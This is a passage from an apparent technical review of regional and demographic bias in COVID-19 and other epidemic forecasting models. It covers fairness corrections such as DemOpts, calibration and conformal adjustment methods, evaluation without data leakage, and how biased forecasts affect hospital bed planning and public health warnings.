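They also conclude that deep learning and ensemble models gave the most balanced results. The urbanization results support this, with a gap between rural and large metropolitan counties of 4.4% for deep learning models and 9.7% for statistical models. Deep learning models also had a smaller gap for Hispanic populations than compartmental models did, at 19.3% compared with 23.5%. But they had the largest gap of any model type for Black populations, with errors 9.0% smaller than for White populations. In the main regression, deep learning models had slightly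 larger errors overall than compartmental models.

Models that used mobility data had smaller gaps in forecast error for heavily Hispanic and rural counties, despite the uneven coverage of phone data described earlier. These models differed from the others in many ways, so the audit can't show that mobility data made the gaps smaller. Because it used pinball loss throughout, it also can't show whether forecasts for heavily Hispanic counties were too low or too high.

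### A network trained to equalize errors

*Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) presents DemOpts, a method meant to build parity across population groups into training. It changes the loss of a temporal fusion transformer, a network that combines time series with fixed facts about each place. The inputs were the seven-day average of daily cases, travel into the county measured from phones, and the county's racial and ethnic makeup. The data ran from March 18 to November 30, 2020, and 207 days were used for training and 49 for testing. The network forecast cases up to 50 days ahead.

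DemOpts has three steps, which it repeats for each batch of training examples:

1. Calculate the pinball loss L of each forecast, averaged over seven quantiles.
2. Regress these losses on the counties' Asian, Black, Hispanic and White shares and on the horizon. This gives each group j a coefficient βⱼ and a p-value.
3. For every group with a p-value below 0.005, add a penalty that depends on the group's share Dⱼ of the county's population:

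adjusted loss = L + Σ |βⱼ| × Dⱼ × L

For example, if L is 2, the coefficient for Hispanic share is 0.5 and the county is 40% Hispanic, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 and the adjusted loss is 2.4. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the coefficient, the penalty applies whether a group's errors are unusually large or unusually small. Therefore, if the network can influence the coefficient during training, it can reduce the penalty by making good forecasts worse.

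Awasthi and colleagues compared DemOpts with an uncorrected network and three existing corrections. The "individual" and "group" methods increase the loss in proportion to over-forecasts that differ between groups. The "sufficiency" method trains a joint network alongside separate networks for each group. To evaluate the methods, the team labeled each county with its largest group and calculated the average pinball loss per 1,000 residents.

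| Largest group | Counties | No correction | Group | Individual | Sufficiency | DemOpts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 6 | 0.482 | 0.472 | 0.444 | 0.479 | 1.741 |
| Black | 127 | 0.600 | 0.674 | 0.570 | 0.598 | 1.015 |
| Hispanic | 126 | 2.784 | 3.131 | 2.951 | 2.776 | 3.597 |
| White | 2,825 | 2.546 | 2.987 | 2.961 | 2.540 | 3.192 |

Without correction, the loss in Black-majority counties was less than a quarter of that in White-majority counties. The correction method DemOpts brought the ratio of a group's loss to that of White-majority counties closer to 1 for Black-majority counties (from 0.24 to 0.32) and Asian-majority counties (from 0.19 to 0.55), but moved it slightly further from 1 for Hispanic-majority counties (from 1.09 to 1.13). It narrowed the first two gaps by making forecasts worse for every group, raising the loss by 25% in White-majority counties,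 29% in Hispanic-majority counties and 69% in Black-majority counties, and more than tripling it in Asian-majority counties. Only the sufficiency method lowered the loss for all four groups, by less than 1% each.

The paper's significance tests don't match these losses. The tests compare each pair of groups by subtracting one group's average loss from the other's. In the table below, an asterisk marks a significant difference, and the last column shows the difference between the losses in the previous table.

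| Pair | No correction, reported | DemOpts, reported | DemOpts, from the losses above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian minus Black | −0.11 | +1.32 | +0.73 |
| Asian minus Hispanic | −2.30* | −0.77 | −1.86 |
| Asian minus White | −2.06* | −0.96 | −1.45 |
| Black minus Hispanic | −2.18* | −2.09* | −2.58 |
| Black minus White | −1.94* | −2.29* | −2.18 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.23 | −0.19 | +0.41 |

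The reported DemOpts differences agree with the losses in an earlier version of the paper, *DemOpts* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2024). Those losses were 2.938 in Asian-majority counties, 1.611 in Black-majority, 3.709 in Hispanic-majority and 3.906 in White-majority counties. The published paper apparently has updated losses but the old test results. Its discussion also repeats the old reductions in the error ratio's distance from 1, which were 69.4% for Asian-majority and 23% for Black-majority counties. The new figures imply reductions of about 44% and 11%.

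The claim that DemOpts achieved parity for Asian-majority counties therefore depends on the earlier run, and a test with only six such counties could easily miss a real difference. In the new losses, the difference between Black-majority and White-majority counties stayed significant and grew from 1.94 to 2.18, although the ratio improved. Whether DemOpts brought Black-majority counties closer to parity therefore depends on whether parity is measured by the ratio or the difference.

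### Why the gap changes direction between studies

The studies differ on which communities have larger errors. Smolyak and colleagues found higher errors in majority-Black counties than in majority-White ones in 2020, but the uncorrected network had much lower errors in majority-Black counties that autumn. The hub audit found the largest errors in Hispanic areas and, at first, in Black areas.

Dividing errors by population is probably part of the explanation. Suppose two counties of 100,000 people record 1,000 and 200 cases, and both forecasts are 20% too low. The errors are 2 cases per 1,000 residents in the first county and 0.4 in the second, so the first forecast looks five times worse. Dividing by cases instead would make the errors equal. Error per resident therefore partly reflects how intense the epidemic was in each county, so a group's counties can look badly forecast simply because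 a wave was passing through them.

The timing of the studies fits this explanation. The summer 2020 wave was strongest in the South and Southwest, where most Black- and Hispanic-majority counties are, and the audit's first phase began that July. By October and November, when the DemOpts team tested its networks, the worst outbreaks were in the Midwest and the mountain states, where most counties have large White majorities. Late response would add to the effect, because a network trained mostly on earlier months would probably forecast too few cases in those states.

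This is an inference from the dates and places, since none of the studies tested it. Researchers could test it directly by calculating signed log errors for each group of counties and comparing counties at the same stage of a wave. If the gaps between groups mostly disappeared, the location of the epidemic would explain them better than any lasting difference in forecast accuracy between communities.

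### Whether equal errors are worth pursuing

The argument for parity in forecast accuracy is based on how agencies use forecasts. Abrar and colleagues point out that case forecasts informed decisions about hospital beds and stay-at-home orders, so larger errors for a minority group could lead to an unfair distribution of resources. *Exploring Bias and Prediction Metrics to Characterise the Fairness of Machine Learning* (Raza, Shaban-Nejad and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that less accurate public health predictions for disadvantaged groups can produce interventions that don't fit their needs.

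Parity in forecast errors matters most when communities compete for a fixed supply. Suppose two counties will each have 150 patients, and a state divides 240 courses of a drug in proportion to the forecasts. If the forecasts are 150 and 100, the counties get 144 and 96 courses. If both forecasts are 100, each county gets 120, so the split is fair even though one forecast is worse. But if the forecasts are 200 and 100, the counties get 160 and 80 even though the errors are equal in size. A fair split requires equal signed relative errors, which comparing pinball losses does not measure.

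Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to what they call levelling down when the loss to one group is not needed to help another. Levelling down means achieving equality by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the rest. They argue that it harms people for no benefit where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine, and misses a chance to help those who are badly served. They think developers level down because they measure fairness only as a gap between groups and ignore how well each group does. They write mainly about systems that classify people, for example in cancer screening, but the reasoning also applies to forecasts.

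DemOpts improved no group's forecasts, and the largest percentage increases in loss were in Asian- and Black-majority counties, which the method treats as protected groups. In the earlier version of the paper, Awasthi and colleagues defended increases of 1 to 2.5 cases per 1,000 people as small and acceptable if parity requires them, but they are not small for counties that started with a loss of about 0.5. Equal errors might still make the allocation of supplies fairer, as in the drug example, but the study reports neither signed errors nor any allocation.

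Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards instead of equal performance, so that developers have to improve results for groups below the standard and have no reason to worsen them for anyone else. For forecasts, the standard could be a maximum loss for each group of counties. If the maximum were 2.5 per 1,000 residents, the uncorrected network would fail in Hispanic- and White-majority counties. DemOpts would fail by a wider margin, because it raised the highest group loss from 2.784 to 3.597.

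## Correcting regional bias

Some corrections for regional bias, such as province-specific fine-tuning, the DemOpts penalty, and training on corrected case counts, change how a network learns. Most of the corrections below leave the network unchanged and use its past errors to adjust its forecasts. These adjustments work only if future errors resemble past ones.

### Regional offsets and ratios

The simplest correction estimates a region's average error at each horizon and removes it from the next forecast. On the log scale, this means multiplying the forecast by a ratio:

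corrected forecast = forecast × e^(−b)

where b is the region's estimated mean log error. If forecasts have typically been 20% too low, b is −0.22 and the ratio is 1.25. Every quantile gets the same ratio.

A short record makes b unreliable, so a forecaster should use the shrunken estimate instead. In the earlier example, a small state's measured bias of −0.40 shrank to −0.12. The correction would then raise a forecast of 100 admissions to 113, not 149.

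Separate corrections for each region may add little when the record is short. *TREA-Net* (Shukla, Panja and colleagues, 2026) forecast weekly dengue cases in 15 Malaysian and 22 Mexican states, using two years of local data to tune a correction. One version used a single scale and offset for all states in a country, and another used a separate pair for each state. The mean absolute error in Malaysia was 25.5 cases with both versions. In Mexico it was 51.2 with the shared pair and 50.8 with separate ones. The states may have had similar biases, or two years may have been too short to estimate the differences.

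### When the bias changes sign

A fixed correction fails if forecasts are too low in outbreaks and too high at other times. Suppose a region records 500 admissions in each of 10 outbreak weeks and 50 in each of 40 quiet weeks. Its forecasts are 30% too low in the outbreak weeks and 5% too high in the quiet ones. The average percentage error is (10 × −30 + 40 × 5)/50 = −2%, and the average error in admissions is −28. The table shows the effect of three fixed corrections.

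| Correction | Error in outbreak weeks | Error in quiet weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −30% | +5% |
| Divide by 0.98, to remove the average percentage error | −29% | +7% |
| Multiply by 1.25, the ratio of total recorded to total forecast admissions | −12.5% | +31% |
| Add 28 admissions | −24% | +61% |

The first correction barely improves forecasts during outbreaks, when accuracy matters most. The other two help more during outbreaks, but only by making forecasts for quiet weeks much worse.

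Using a separate ratio for each phase would solve the problem if the forecaster always knew the phase. Suppose a rule based on recent growth flags eight of the ten outbreak weeks, but also four quiet ones. The average error in the flagged weeks is −18%, so the forecaster divides those forecasts by 0.82. The corrected forecasts are still 14% too low in the eight outbreak weeks and are 29% too high in the four quiet weeks. The correction does not raise the forecasts for the two outbreak weeks that the rule missed, probably the first two.

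Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, avoid classifying phases. Their correction, epimodulation, reflects the fact that an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. It multiplies each forecast by

e^(−θ × sum of the forecasts up to that date)

and estimates θ for each region from the errors of its past forecasts. For example, suppose a model forecasts 200, 300, 450 and 675 admissions for the next four weeks and θ is 0.0002. The corrected forecasts are 192, 271, 372 and 488, so the correction grows from 4% to 28%.

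Gibson and colleagues added this correction to three simple statistical models of hospital admissions in US states and territories. Mean absolute error fell by 8–13% for COVID-19 and 18–23% for influenza. The gains were concentrated around peaks, and error fell by an average of 21% in the first Omicron wave. The correction also improved the US hub ensemble's forecasts by 5% overall and by 10% before and during peaks.

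These results measure total error, without separating over-forecasts from under-forecasts. Because the correction factor is never above 1, the method can reduce over-forecasts near a peak but can't raise forecasts that are too low during growth. In a simulated epidemic, θ stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow. Once θ is above zero, the correction could further lower forecasts that are already too low as the next wave rises.

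### Recalibrating the whole distribution

An offset moves a forecast distribution but does not correct its shape. Recalibration can do both. The forecaster first calculates where each past observation fell in its forecast distribution (its PIT value), then the share of these values at or below each level p, called G(p). The corrected probability of an outcome at or below y is

F*(y) = G(F(y))

where F(y) is the original probability. In the earlier table of one-sided coverage, half of the observations fell at or below the 0.75 quantile of the model that forecast too low. Recalibration would therefore make that quantile the new median. But only 80% of observations fell at or below the old 0.95 quantile, which becomes the new 0.80 quantile. The forecaster has to extrapolate to find a new 0.95 quantile, the one a hospital may need most.

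Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, tested recalibration on 27 influenza forecasters over nine seasons, for ten US regions and the whole country. To limit overfitting, they combined three versions of the correction: a smoothed version of the record, a simple two-parameter curve, and no correction.

Bias can also change sign during a season. Forecasters who expect too little change from week to week have PIT values that are too high before the peak and too low after it. Rumack and colleagues therefore corrected a forecast for week 6 of a season using only forecasts from weeks 3 to 9 of other seasons. This suits influenza, which peaks at roughly the same time each winter, but it would probably have worked badly for COVID-19, whose waves came at irregular times.

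For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, recalibration improved the average log score, which rewards giving a high probability to the actual outcome, for nearly all the forecasters. It also made the PIT values almost evenly distributed for all but two very poor forecasters. For the season's onset date and the timing and height of its peak, recalibration helped only about three-quarters of the forecasters.

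This is strong evidence of better calibration overall, but not of less regional bias. Rumack and colleagues pooled all locations to estimate G, which can hide opposite regional biases just as a pooled PIT histogram can. They did not report signed errors by region.

### Conformal adjustment

Conformal prediction sets an interval's width from past errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. For a basic 90% interval, the forecaster sorts n past absolute errors and takes the one at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. That error becomes the margin on each side of the forecast. If future errors behave like past ones, the interval will contain the outcome at least 90% of the time.

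Prediction intervals based on past absolute errors can widen around a biased forecast but can't shift to correct the bias, because absolute errors don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) describes an early pandemic version of this method that based each US county's interval on the largest normalized absolute error of the previous five days.

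With signed errors, forecasters can adjust each end of a prediction interval separately. In a hypothetical region, 5% of past forecasts were more than 60 admissions too low, 5% were more than 10 too high, and 10% were off by more than 50 in either direction. For a forecast of 100, absolute errors give an interval of 50 to 150, while signed errors give 90 to 160. The signed interval extends further above the forecast than below it because past forecasts were usually too low.

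#### Coverage on average and in each region

The basic guarantee applies to the average over all forecasts. If a forecaster uses one margin for ten regions, the intervals could contain 95% of outcomes in nine regions and 45% in the tenth, and average coverage would still be 90%. In one test in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026), a standard method's 90% intervals contained 92.3% of outcomes overall, but coverage ranged from 86.3% to 100% across four groups. The test grouped cases by similar inputs rather than by place, but coverage can also vary this way between places.

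Coverage can vary much more than this between places. In *Evaluating the contribution of weather variables to machine learning forecasts*, Adams, Milando and colleagues (2025) used XGBoost to forecast visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, in 113 Brazilian municipalities. Their 95% intervals contained between 50.0% and 88.1% of the observations, depending on the municipality, with a median of 80.1%. The intervals, which were not conformal, were too narrow everywhere, probably because they reflected only the differences among 100 refitted models.

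Calculating a separate margin for each region avoids averaging across regions but requires more data. A 90% interval based on eight past errors would need the ninth-smallest error as its margin, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite. *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes this problem for small groups and instead groups cases with similar inputs. Intervals based on signed errors, with 5% in each tail, require at least 19 past errors, and many more if the errors are autocorrelated.

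#### Adjusting the intervals as errors arrive

Past errors are a poor guide when a new wave starts. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, update the margin after each outcome:

new margin = old margin + η × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the intended share of misses, and η sets the step size. For the upper end of an 80% interval, α is 0.1. If η is 20 deaths, each outcome above the interval raises the margin by 18 deaths, and each week without one lowers it by 2.

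A correction based on past misses adapts slowly when forecasts are made four weeks ahead, because the forecaster learns of each miss four weeks later. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore added a second model to predict the coming errors from past forecasts, cases and deaths in all 50 states. They tested the method on the US hub ensemble's forecasts of deaths in California. During ten weeks of the winter 2020–21 wave, deaths fell outside the ensemble's 80% intervals eight times, because its forecasts were consistently too low. With the correction, this happened three times. The correction could learn from other states because most of them had the winter wave at about the same time.

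This is direct evidence that a correction can counter under-forecasting in a region, though Angelopoulos and colleagues measured coverage, not mean signed error. They also warn that the second model can make intervals less reliable if the errors have no predictable pattern.

The mathematical guarantee for these intervals applies only to their average coverage over the long run. Intervals that contain every outcome in 40 quiet weeks and half of those in 10 outbreak weeks have 90% coverage over all 50 weeks. An evaluator should therefore also calculate coverage over short periods, as *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) does for COVID-19 cases in US counties.

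Conformal intervals can contain too few outcomes when an epidemic changes. In the dengue study, Shukla and colleagues used a method that updates its record of errors over time, but its 90% intervals contained only about 87% of outcomes in Mexico and 81% in Malaysia. The method's initial errors came from mostly quiet periods, while the test periods had larger peaks.

### Networks trained on another model's errors

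A network can learn how another model's errors depend on the season, the weather or recent cases. The forecaster runs the original model on past dates, trains the network to predict the errors, and subtracts the predicted error from each new forecast. Unlike a fixed offset, this correction can change sign from week to week, but the network needs enough past waves to learn when the sign changes.

*DeepGLEAM* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. It builds on GLEAM, which simulates an epidemic in more than 3,200 areas of the world connected by commuting and flights. Wu and colleagues trained a recurrent graph network on the errors in GLEAM's COVID-19 death forecasts for the 50 US states, using air travel to link the states. They had only 16 weeks of data, from May to September 2020.

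| Weeks ahead | RMSE of GLEAM | RMSE after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73.6 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 57.7 |
| 3 | 73.8 | 70.1 |
| 4 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

The average improvement was 6.6%, but there was no improvement at four weeks. A network that forecast deaths directly did far worse, with an RMSE between 162 and 240. Wu and colleagues write that their method reduces bias, but their results show only that total error fell.

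Hao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-mechanistic modeling strategy for infectious diseases forecasting*, report a much larger improvement. They fitted a compartmental model to COVID-19 cases in 49 US states, then trained an LSTM with the pinball loss to predict the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles of the compartmental model's errors. The LSTM's inputs were the previous 12 days of cases and errors, plus weather and travel data. For forecasts seven days ahead, the correction reduced the average relative error by more than 50%. The average error on the day of the peak fell from 40% to 10%.

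The comparison favored the correction, partly because the compartmental model had a constant transmission rate and was easy to improve on. An LSTM that forecast cases directly was about as accurate as the corrected model up to two weeks ahead. Hao and colleagues also split the data by state instead of by date, training on 39 states and testing on the other 10. When correcting forecasts for Texas, the network could therefore have learned from errors in Louisiana in the same weeks or later. A forecaster working in real time would not have that information, so the improvement would probably be smaller. The relative error they used has no sign, so it does not show whether the bias fell in any state.

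The dengue study used a stricter test. Shukla and colleagues trained a small network on Colombian and Nicaraguan data to correct other models' forecasts, then applied it to later weeks in Mexico and Malaysia, re-estimating only the shared scale and offset. The network's inputs were the original forecast, the forecast of a simple epidemic model that uses temperature and rainfall, and the difference between the two.

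The correction lowered the mean absolute error of TiRex, a pretrained time-series model, by an average of 7.1%. It reduced over-forecasting in plots for two states, Negeri Sembilan in Malaysia and Morelos in Mexico, where forecasts had stayed too high while cases fell, but Shukla and colleagues don't report average signed errors. They also found significant improvements in nine of ten comparisons across five models. Those tests compared repeated training runs on the same epidemics, so they don't show that the gains would recur in new epidemics.

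### Combining models with different biases

If an ensemble averages its members' forecasts, its signed error is the average of theirs. If one model's forecasts are 20% too low in a region and another's are 10% too high, weighting the first by one-third and the second by two-thirds removes the bias. If both models forecast too low, one by 20% and the other by 10%, every weighted average is between 10% and 20% too low.

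Ensemble members often share a bias because they use the same data and respond late to the same waves. Coroneo and colleagues found that all eight teams they studied forecast too few US deaths on average. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the hub ensemble's forecasts for California were too low because most of its members ignored the links between states. Taking the median doesn't correct the bias when most of the members' forecasts are too low.

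Region-specific weights can cancel biases that differ from place to place, but a forecaster has to estimate them from the same short, autocorrelated records used to estimate regional offsets. Equal weights are safer when the record covers only one or two waves.

The order of combining and recalibrating forecasts also matters. An average of several models' probabilities is generally miscalibrated, even if each model is well calibrated. Rumack and colleagues tried both orders on the influenza forecasts. Both improved on the original ensemble, but combining first worked better.

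### Synthetic training data

If a network's forecasts respond late because its training data contained too few outbreaks, training on simulated outbreaks may help. *Leveraging Synthetic and Genetic Data to Improve Epidemic Forecasting* (Osthus, Murph and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small transformers that forecast COVID-19 cases in US states but were not trained on COVID-19 data. One training set had about 2,000 real series for other respiratory diseases. The others included about 36,600 synthetic series from a simulation of evolving viruses, with noise and outliers added to imitate real surveillance.

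Networks trained on synthetic data were generally more accurate than those trained on real data, and combining the two worked best. The amount of data did not fully explain this, because the differences remained when the training sets were the same size. The synthetic series may have been more like the COVID-19 series than the real training data were. A classifier trained to tell real series from synthetic ones labeled more than 90% of the COVID-19 series as synthetic.

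Osthus and colleagues also forecast each virus variant separately and added up the results. With both kinds of training data, this gave a mean absolute error 22% below the persistence baseline. The variant data helped mostly when cases were falling or about to fall. During a rise, or just before one, the networks without variant data did about as well or slightly better. The improvement therefore probably came more from reducing over-forecasts after peaks than from predicting growth earlier, but the study reports only total error and coverage.

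Between July 2020 and December 2021, four of the eight versions had a better weighted interval score than the US hub ensemble. The new networks had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the hub teams, they received case counts as revised by September 2023 and variant data without the usual delay.

### Testing a correction without later data

A correction needs a stricter test than an ordinary forecast, because it learns from outcomes as well as forecasts. The main rule is that on each forecast date it may use only errors that were already known. For someone forecasting at the end of week 20, these are the latest past forecasts with usable errors:

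| Horizon | If counts are final at once | If counts take two more weeks to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week ahead | Made in week 19 | Made in week 17 |
| Four weeks ahead | Made in week 16 | Made in week 14 |

*pyconformal* (2026) describes software that applies this rule to conformal intervals. On every forecast date, the software recalculates the margins for each horizon separately, using all the errors known so far. On three real series, the intervals reached the stated 90% coverage without a more elaborate adaptive method. Intervals calibrated on only two past forecasts were usually too narrow.

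The inputs need the same care, because a retrospective test can use data that would not have been available for a real forecast. In the Brazilian study, Adams and colleagues used observed weather from the month they were forecasting and selected past cases by counting back from that month. A forecast for March could therefore use February's cases, even though the model's training data ended in December. They describe the exercise as retrospective, but its accuracy would be hard to match in real use. By contrast, *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* used only COVID-19 data with a record of what was available on each date. Its intervals had close to the stated coverage for US states taken together, though this average could hide differences between states.

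The evaluator should split the data by date, so that every outcome used for training, in any region, comes before the test period. Leaving out one season at a time, as Rumack and colleagues did, lets later seasons influence corrections to earlier ones. The evaluator should also use only data from the earlier period to choose settings such as the amount of shrinkage, the length of the error record and the definition of an outbreak. Otherwise, the chosen settings may be ones that happen to suit the test period.

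The evaluator should report signed errors before and after correction, following the audit procedure described earlier, along with total error and coverage, because a correction can remove a small bias but add enough noise to increase total error. Comparing the regional correction with the uncorrected forecast and with a single national correction shows whether its extra parameters are justified. If the correction does well on these checks, the forecaster can freeze its rules and publish corrected and uncorrected forecasts side by side during the next season, before the outcomes are known, so that later data can't leak into the test.

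## What regional bias does to public health decisions

The harm from a regional bias depends on the decisions people base on the forecast. A forecast that is 20 admissions too low can leave patients without beds in one state and do no harm in another that has beds to spare. If regions share beds, drugs or staff, the harm also depends on the errors in the other regions' forecasts.

### How many beds to prepare

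Suppose a missing bed costs four times as much as an idle one. A planner has prepared x beds and is considering one more. Let F(x) be the probability that the region will need x beds or fewer. The extra bed saves 4 units of cost if the region needs it, which has a probability of 1 − F(x), and wastes 1 unit otherwise. It is worth adding as long as

4 × (1 − F(x)) > 1 × F(x)

which holds until F(x) reaches 0.8. The planner should therefore prepare for the 0.8 quantile. For any pair of costs,

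best quantile level = cost of a missing bed / (cost of a missing bed + cost of an idle bed)

An agency that considers under-forecasting four times as harmful as over-forecasting by the same amount can compare models by the pinball loss at level 0.8 alone, because it weights errors in that ratio. The resulting ranking may differ from one based on the weighted interval score (WIS).

In a constructed example, the number of beds a region will need follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The table shows what happens if a planner uses the 0.8 quantile of a correct forecast, or of the same forecast shifted down or up by 20 beds. The unit of loss is one idle bed.

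| Bias of the forecast | Beds prepared | Chance of a shortage | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −20 | 97 | 56% | 45 |
| None | 117 | 20% | 28 |
| +20 | 137 | 3% | 38 |

The under-forecast raises the expected cost by 61%, and the over-forecast raises it by 36%. With the under-forecast, a planner who accepted a shortage in one week out of five has one in more than half of all weeks under the same plan.

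### Why the safety margin should stay out of the forecast

With the correct forecast, the planner deliberately prepares 17 more beds than the median. The planner knows the size of this margin and can change it if staff become scarcer or idle beds become cheaper, but can't do the same with a bias that nobody has measured.

If a forecaster published 117 as the forecast because hospitals fear shortages, the number would mislead everyone who uses it for something else. A hospital that adds its own margin of 17 would prepare 134 beds. An official who compares the forecast with last week's 100 patients would see growth that the forecaster does not expect. A clinic for which an idle bed is as bad as a missing one needs the median, which it can't recover from the published number.

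Adding up regional margins can also overstate the margin a state needs. If ten regions each have this distribution and each prepare 117 beds, they prepare about 1,170 in total. If their needs vary independently and the state can move patients between them, 1,053 beds would give the same 80% assurance statewide. Waves that hit several regions at once would raise that figure, but the state can calculate it only from forecasts that don't already include a margin. Forecasters can serve all these users by publishing an unbiased set of quantiles and letting each user choose which one to use.

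### Sharing a fixed supply between regions

When regions draw on the same supply, each region's share depends on its forecast relative to the others. Suppose two regions will each need 100 beds, and a state divides beds between them in proportion to their forecasts. The table compares three hypothetical pairs of forecasts in two cases. In the first, the state already has 200 beds. In the second, it sets up as many beds as the two forecasts add up to.

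| Forecasts | Split of 200 existing beds | Patients without a bed | Beds set up to match the forecasts | Patients without a bed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 and 130 | 70 and 130 | 30 | 200 | 30 |
| 70 and 70 | 100 and 100 | 0 | 140 | 60 |
| 130 and 130 | 100 and 100 | 0 | 260 | 0 |

The forecasts of 70 and 130 have the right total, but they leave 30 patients in the first region without a bed while 30 beds sit empty in the second. When both forecasts are 30% too low, the state still divides its beds correctly because each region's share of the total is unchanged. The same bias does the most damage when the state uses the total to decide how many beds to set up. When both forecasts are 30% too high, every patient gets a bed, but a state that follows the forecasts sets up 60 beds too many.

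As in the earlier drug example, a fair split requires equal relative errors. If two forecasts are too low by the same number of beds, the smaller region gets less than its fair share. Suppose two regions need 200 and 50 beds, but the forecasts are 170 and 20. A state that divides 250 beds in proportion to the forecasts would give the regions about 224 and 26, so the smaller region would get little more than half of what it needs.

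Dividing beds in proportion to point forecasts also ignores uncertainty. To leave as few patients as possible without a bed, a state should move beds to the regions where another bed is most likely to be needed, until the chance of a shortage is the same everywhere. If a region's forecast is biased low, its chance of a shortage looks smaller than it is, so the state gives it too few beds.

### How bias moves a warning

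Many governments tie warnings or restrictions to a threshold. If an agency acts when a forecast crosses the threshold, bias in the forecast changes the date on which the agency acts. Suppose log admissions grow by a constant r per day and the forecast has a constant log error of b. The forecast then crosses the threshold |b|/r days late if b is negative (under-forecasting), and the same number of days early if b is positive (over-forecasting).

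A forecast that is 20% too low, such as 120 admissions when the actual count is 150, has a log error of −0.22. The warning then comes about 4.5 days late if admissions double every two weeks (r = 0.05 per day) and nine days late if they double every four weeks. With two-week doubling, a forecast that is 25% too high brings the warning forward by about 4.5 days. It can also trigger unnecessary measures if it reaches 125 admissions in a wave that would have peaked at 100.

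An agency can instead act when the probability of crossing the threshold is high enough. If a missed warning is four times as bad as a false alarm, the reasoning used for beds gives a trigger of 20%. *Assessing real-time Zika risk in the United States* argues that policymakers should state their tolerance openly, for example by saying whether a 5%, 10% or 80% chance of an epidemic justifies a pregnancy advisory. It also recommends earlier triggers where few cases get reported. Biased forecasts can make an agency act at a different probability from the one it chose. With the forecast distribution that was 20 too low, an agency that means to act at 20% would wait until the true probability was 56%.

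Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023), in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, write that risk metrics such as the CDC's Community Levels have not reliably predicted key outcomes, and that it has often been unclear how these metrics weigh false alarms against missed ones.

Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, simulated the effects of different triggers for Austin, Texas. Their system has four stages of restrictions, and the stage changes when the seven-day average of daily hospital admissions crosses 10, 20 or 120. They assumed that each step up multiplied the daily social and economic cost by ten. They then searched for the thresholds with the lowest expected cost that kept intensive care (ICU) demand within 331 beds with at least 95% probability. These are the results for 300 simulated epidemics over about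 a year:

| Rule for changing stages | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of exceeding ICU capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four stages, designed to protect ICU beds | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, designed to protect ICU beds | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, designed to protect hospital beds overall | 0 | 20% |
| France's rule, based on ICU occupancy | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard Global Health Institute's rule, based on case rates | 42 | 0% |

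The French rule led to more days of strict measures than the first rule and a far greater risk of overload. ICU occupancy rises late in a wave, so by the time the rule triggers, a short lockdown may no longer be enough. A late warning therefore may not reduce restrictions. The Harvard rule prevented overload but required four more weeks in the strictest stage. These comparisons favor the first rule because Yang and colleagues designed it with the same simulation model that they used for the test. All the rules also relied on observed data, so the comparisons show the harm from acting early or late but don't measure the harm from a biased forecast.

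False alarms can also reduce trust in later warnings, especially in small regions. Between May 2020 and September 2021, Italy's national health institute rated every region's risk each week. According to *COVID-19 response*, small clusters in the early months sometimes moved a small region from low to moderate risk and back. Experts misread these changes as false alarms, and some began to distrust the method, although the ratings were consistent with the data.

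### Forecasts that were too high in Austin

Austin also has a detailed record of how officials used forecasts that tended to be too high. The University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium produced these forecasts with a compartmental model, so the record is evidence about how people use biased forecasts but not directly about deep learning.

*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) examined the forecasts made on 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022. It classified a date as "rising" if the outcome's average daily change over the previous 14 days was above zero, and "falling" otherwise. The table shows the mean signed errors implied by the paper's regressions.

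| Days ahead | Hospitalizations, falling | Hospitalizations, rising | ICU patients, falling | ICU patients, rising | Daily deaths, falling | Daily deaths, rising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +20 | +29 | +12 | +17 | +1.0 | +2.8 |
| 5 | +21 | +39 | +11 | +22 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| 10 | +25 | +63 | +11 | +30 | +1.5 | +2.8 |
| 20 | +43 | +169 | +15 | +74 | +1.7 | +4.0 |

Every mean error is positive, and the largest are for forecasts 20 days ahead on rising dates. An excess of 74 ICU patients is more than a third of the 200 ICU beds that Austin's hospitals thought they could provide for COVID-19 in the winter of 2020–21. The median errors were also positive, so a few extreme forecasts can't explain the result. The excess of 20 hospitalizations one day ahead is harder to interpret. A wrong growth rate would have little effect in one day, so the model's starting level may have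 been too high, or the two data sets may have counted patients differently.

The regressions treat forecasts made a few days apart as independent, which overstates the statistical significance, and the period contains only a handful of waves. Sudhakar and colleagues also extend their conclusions to all compartmental models, but results from one model in one city can't support that. In Australia, the forecasts that Moss and colleagues evaluated came partly from compartmental models and were usually too low at the start of a wave.

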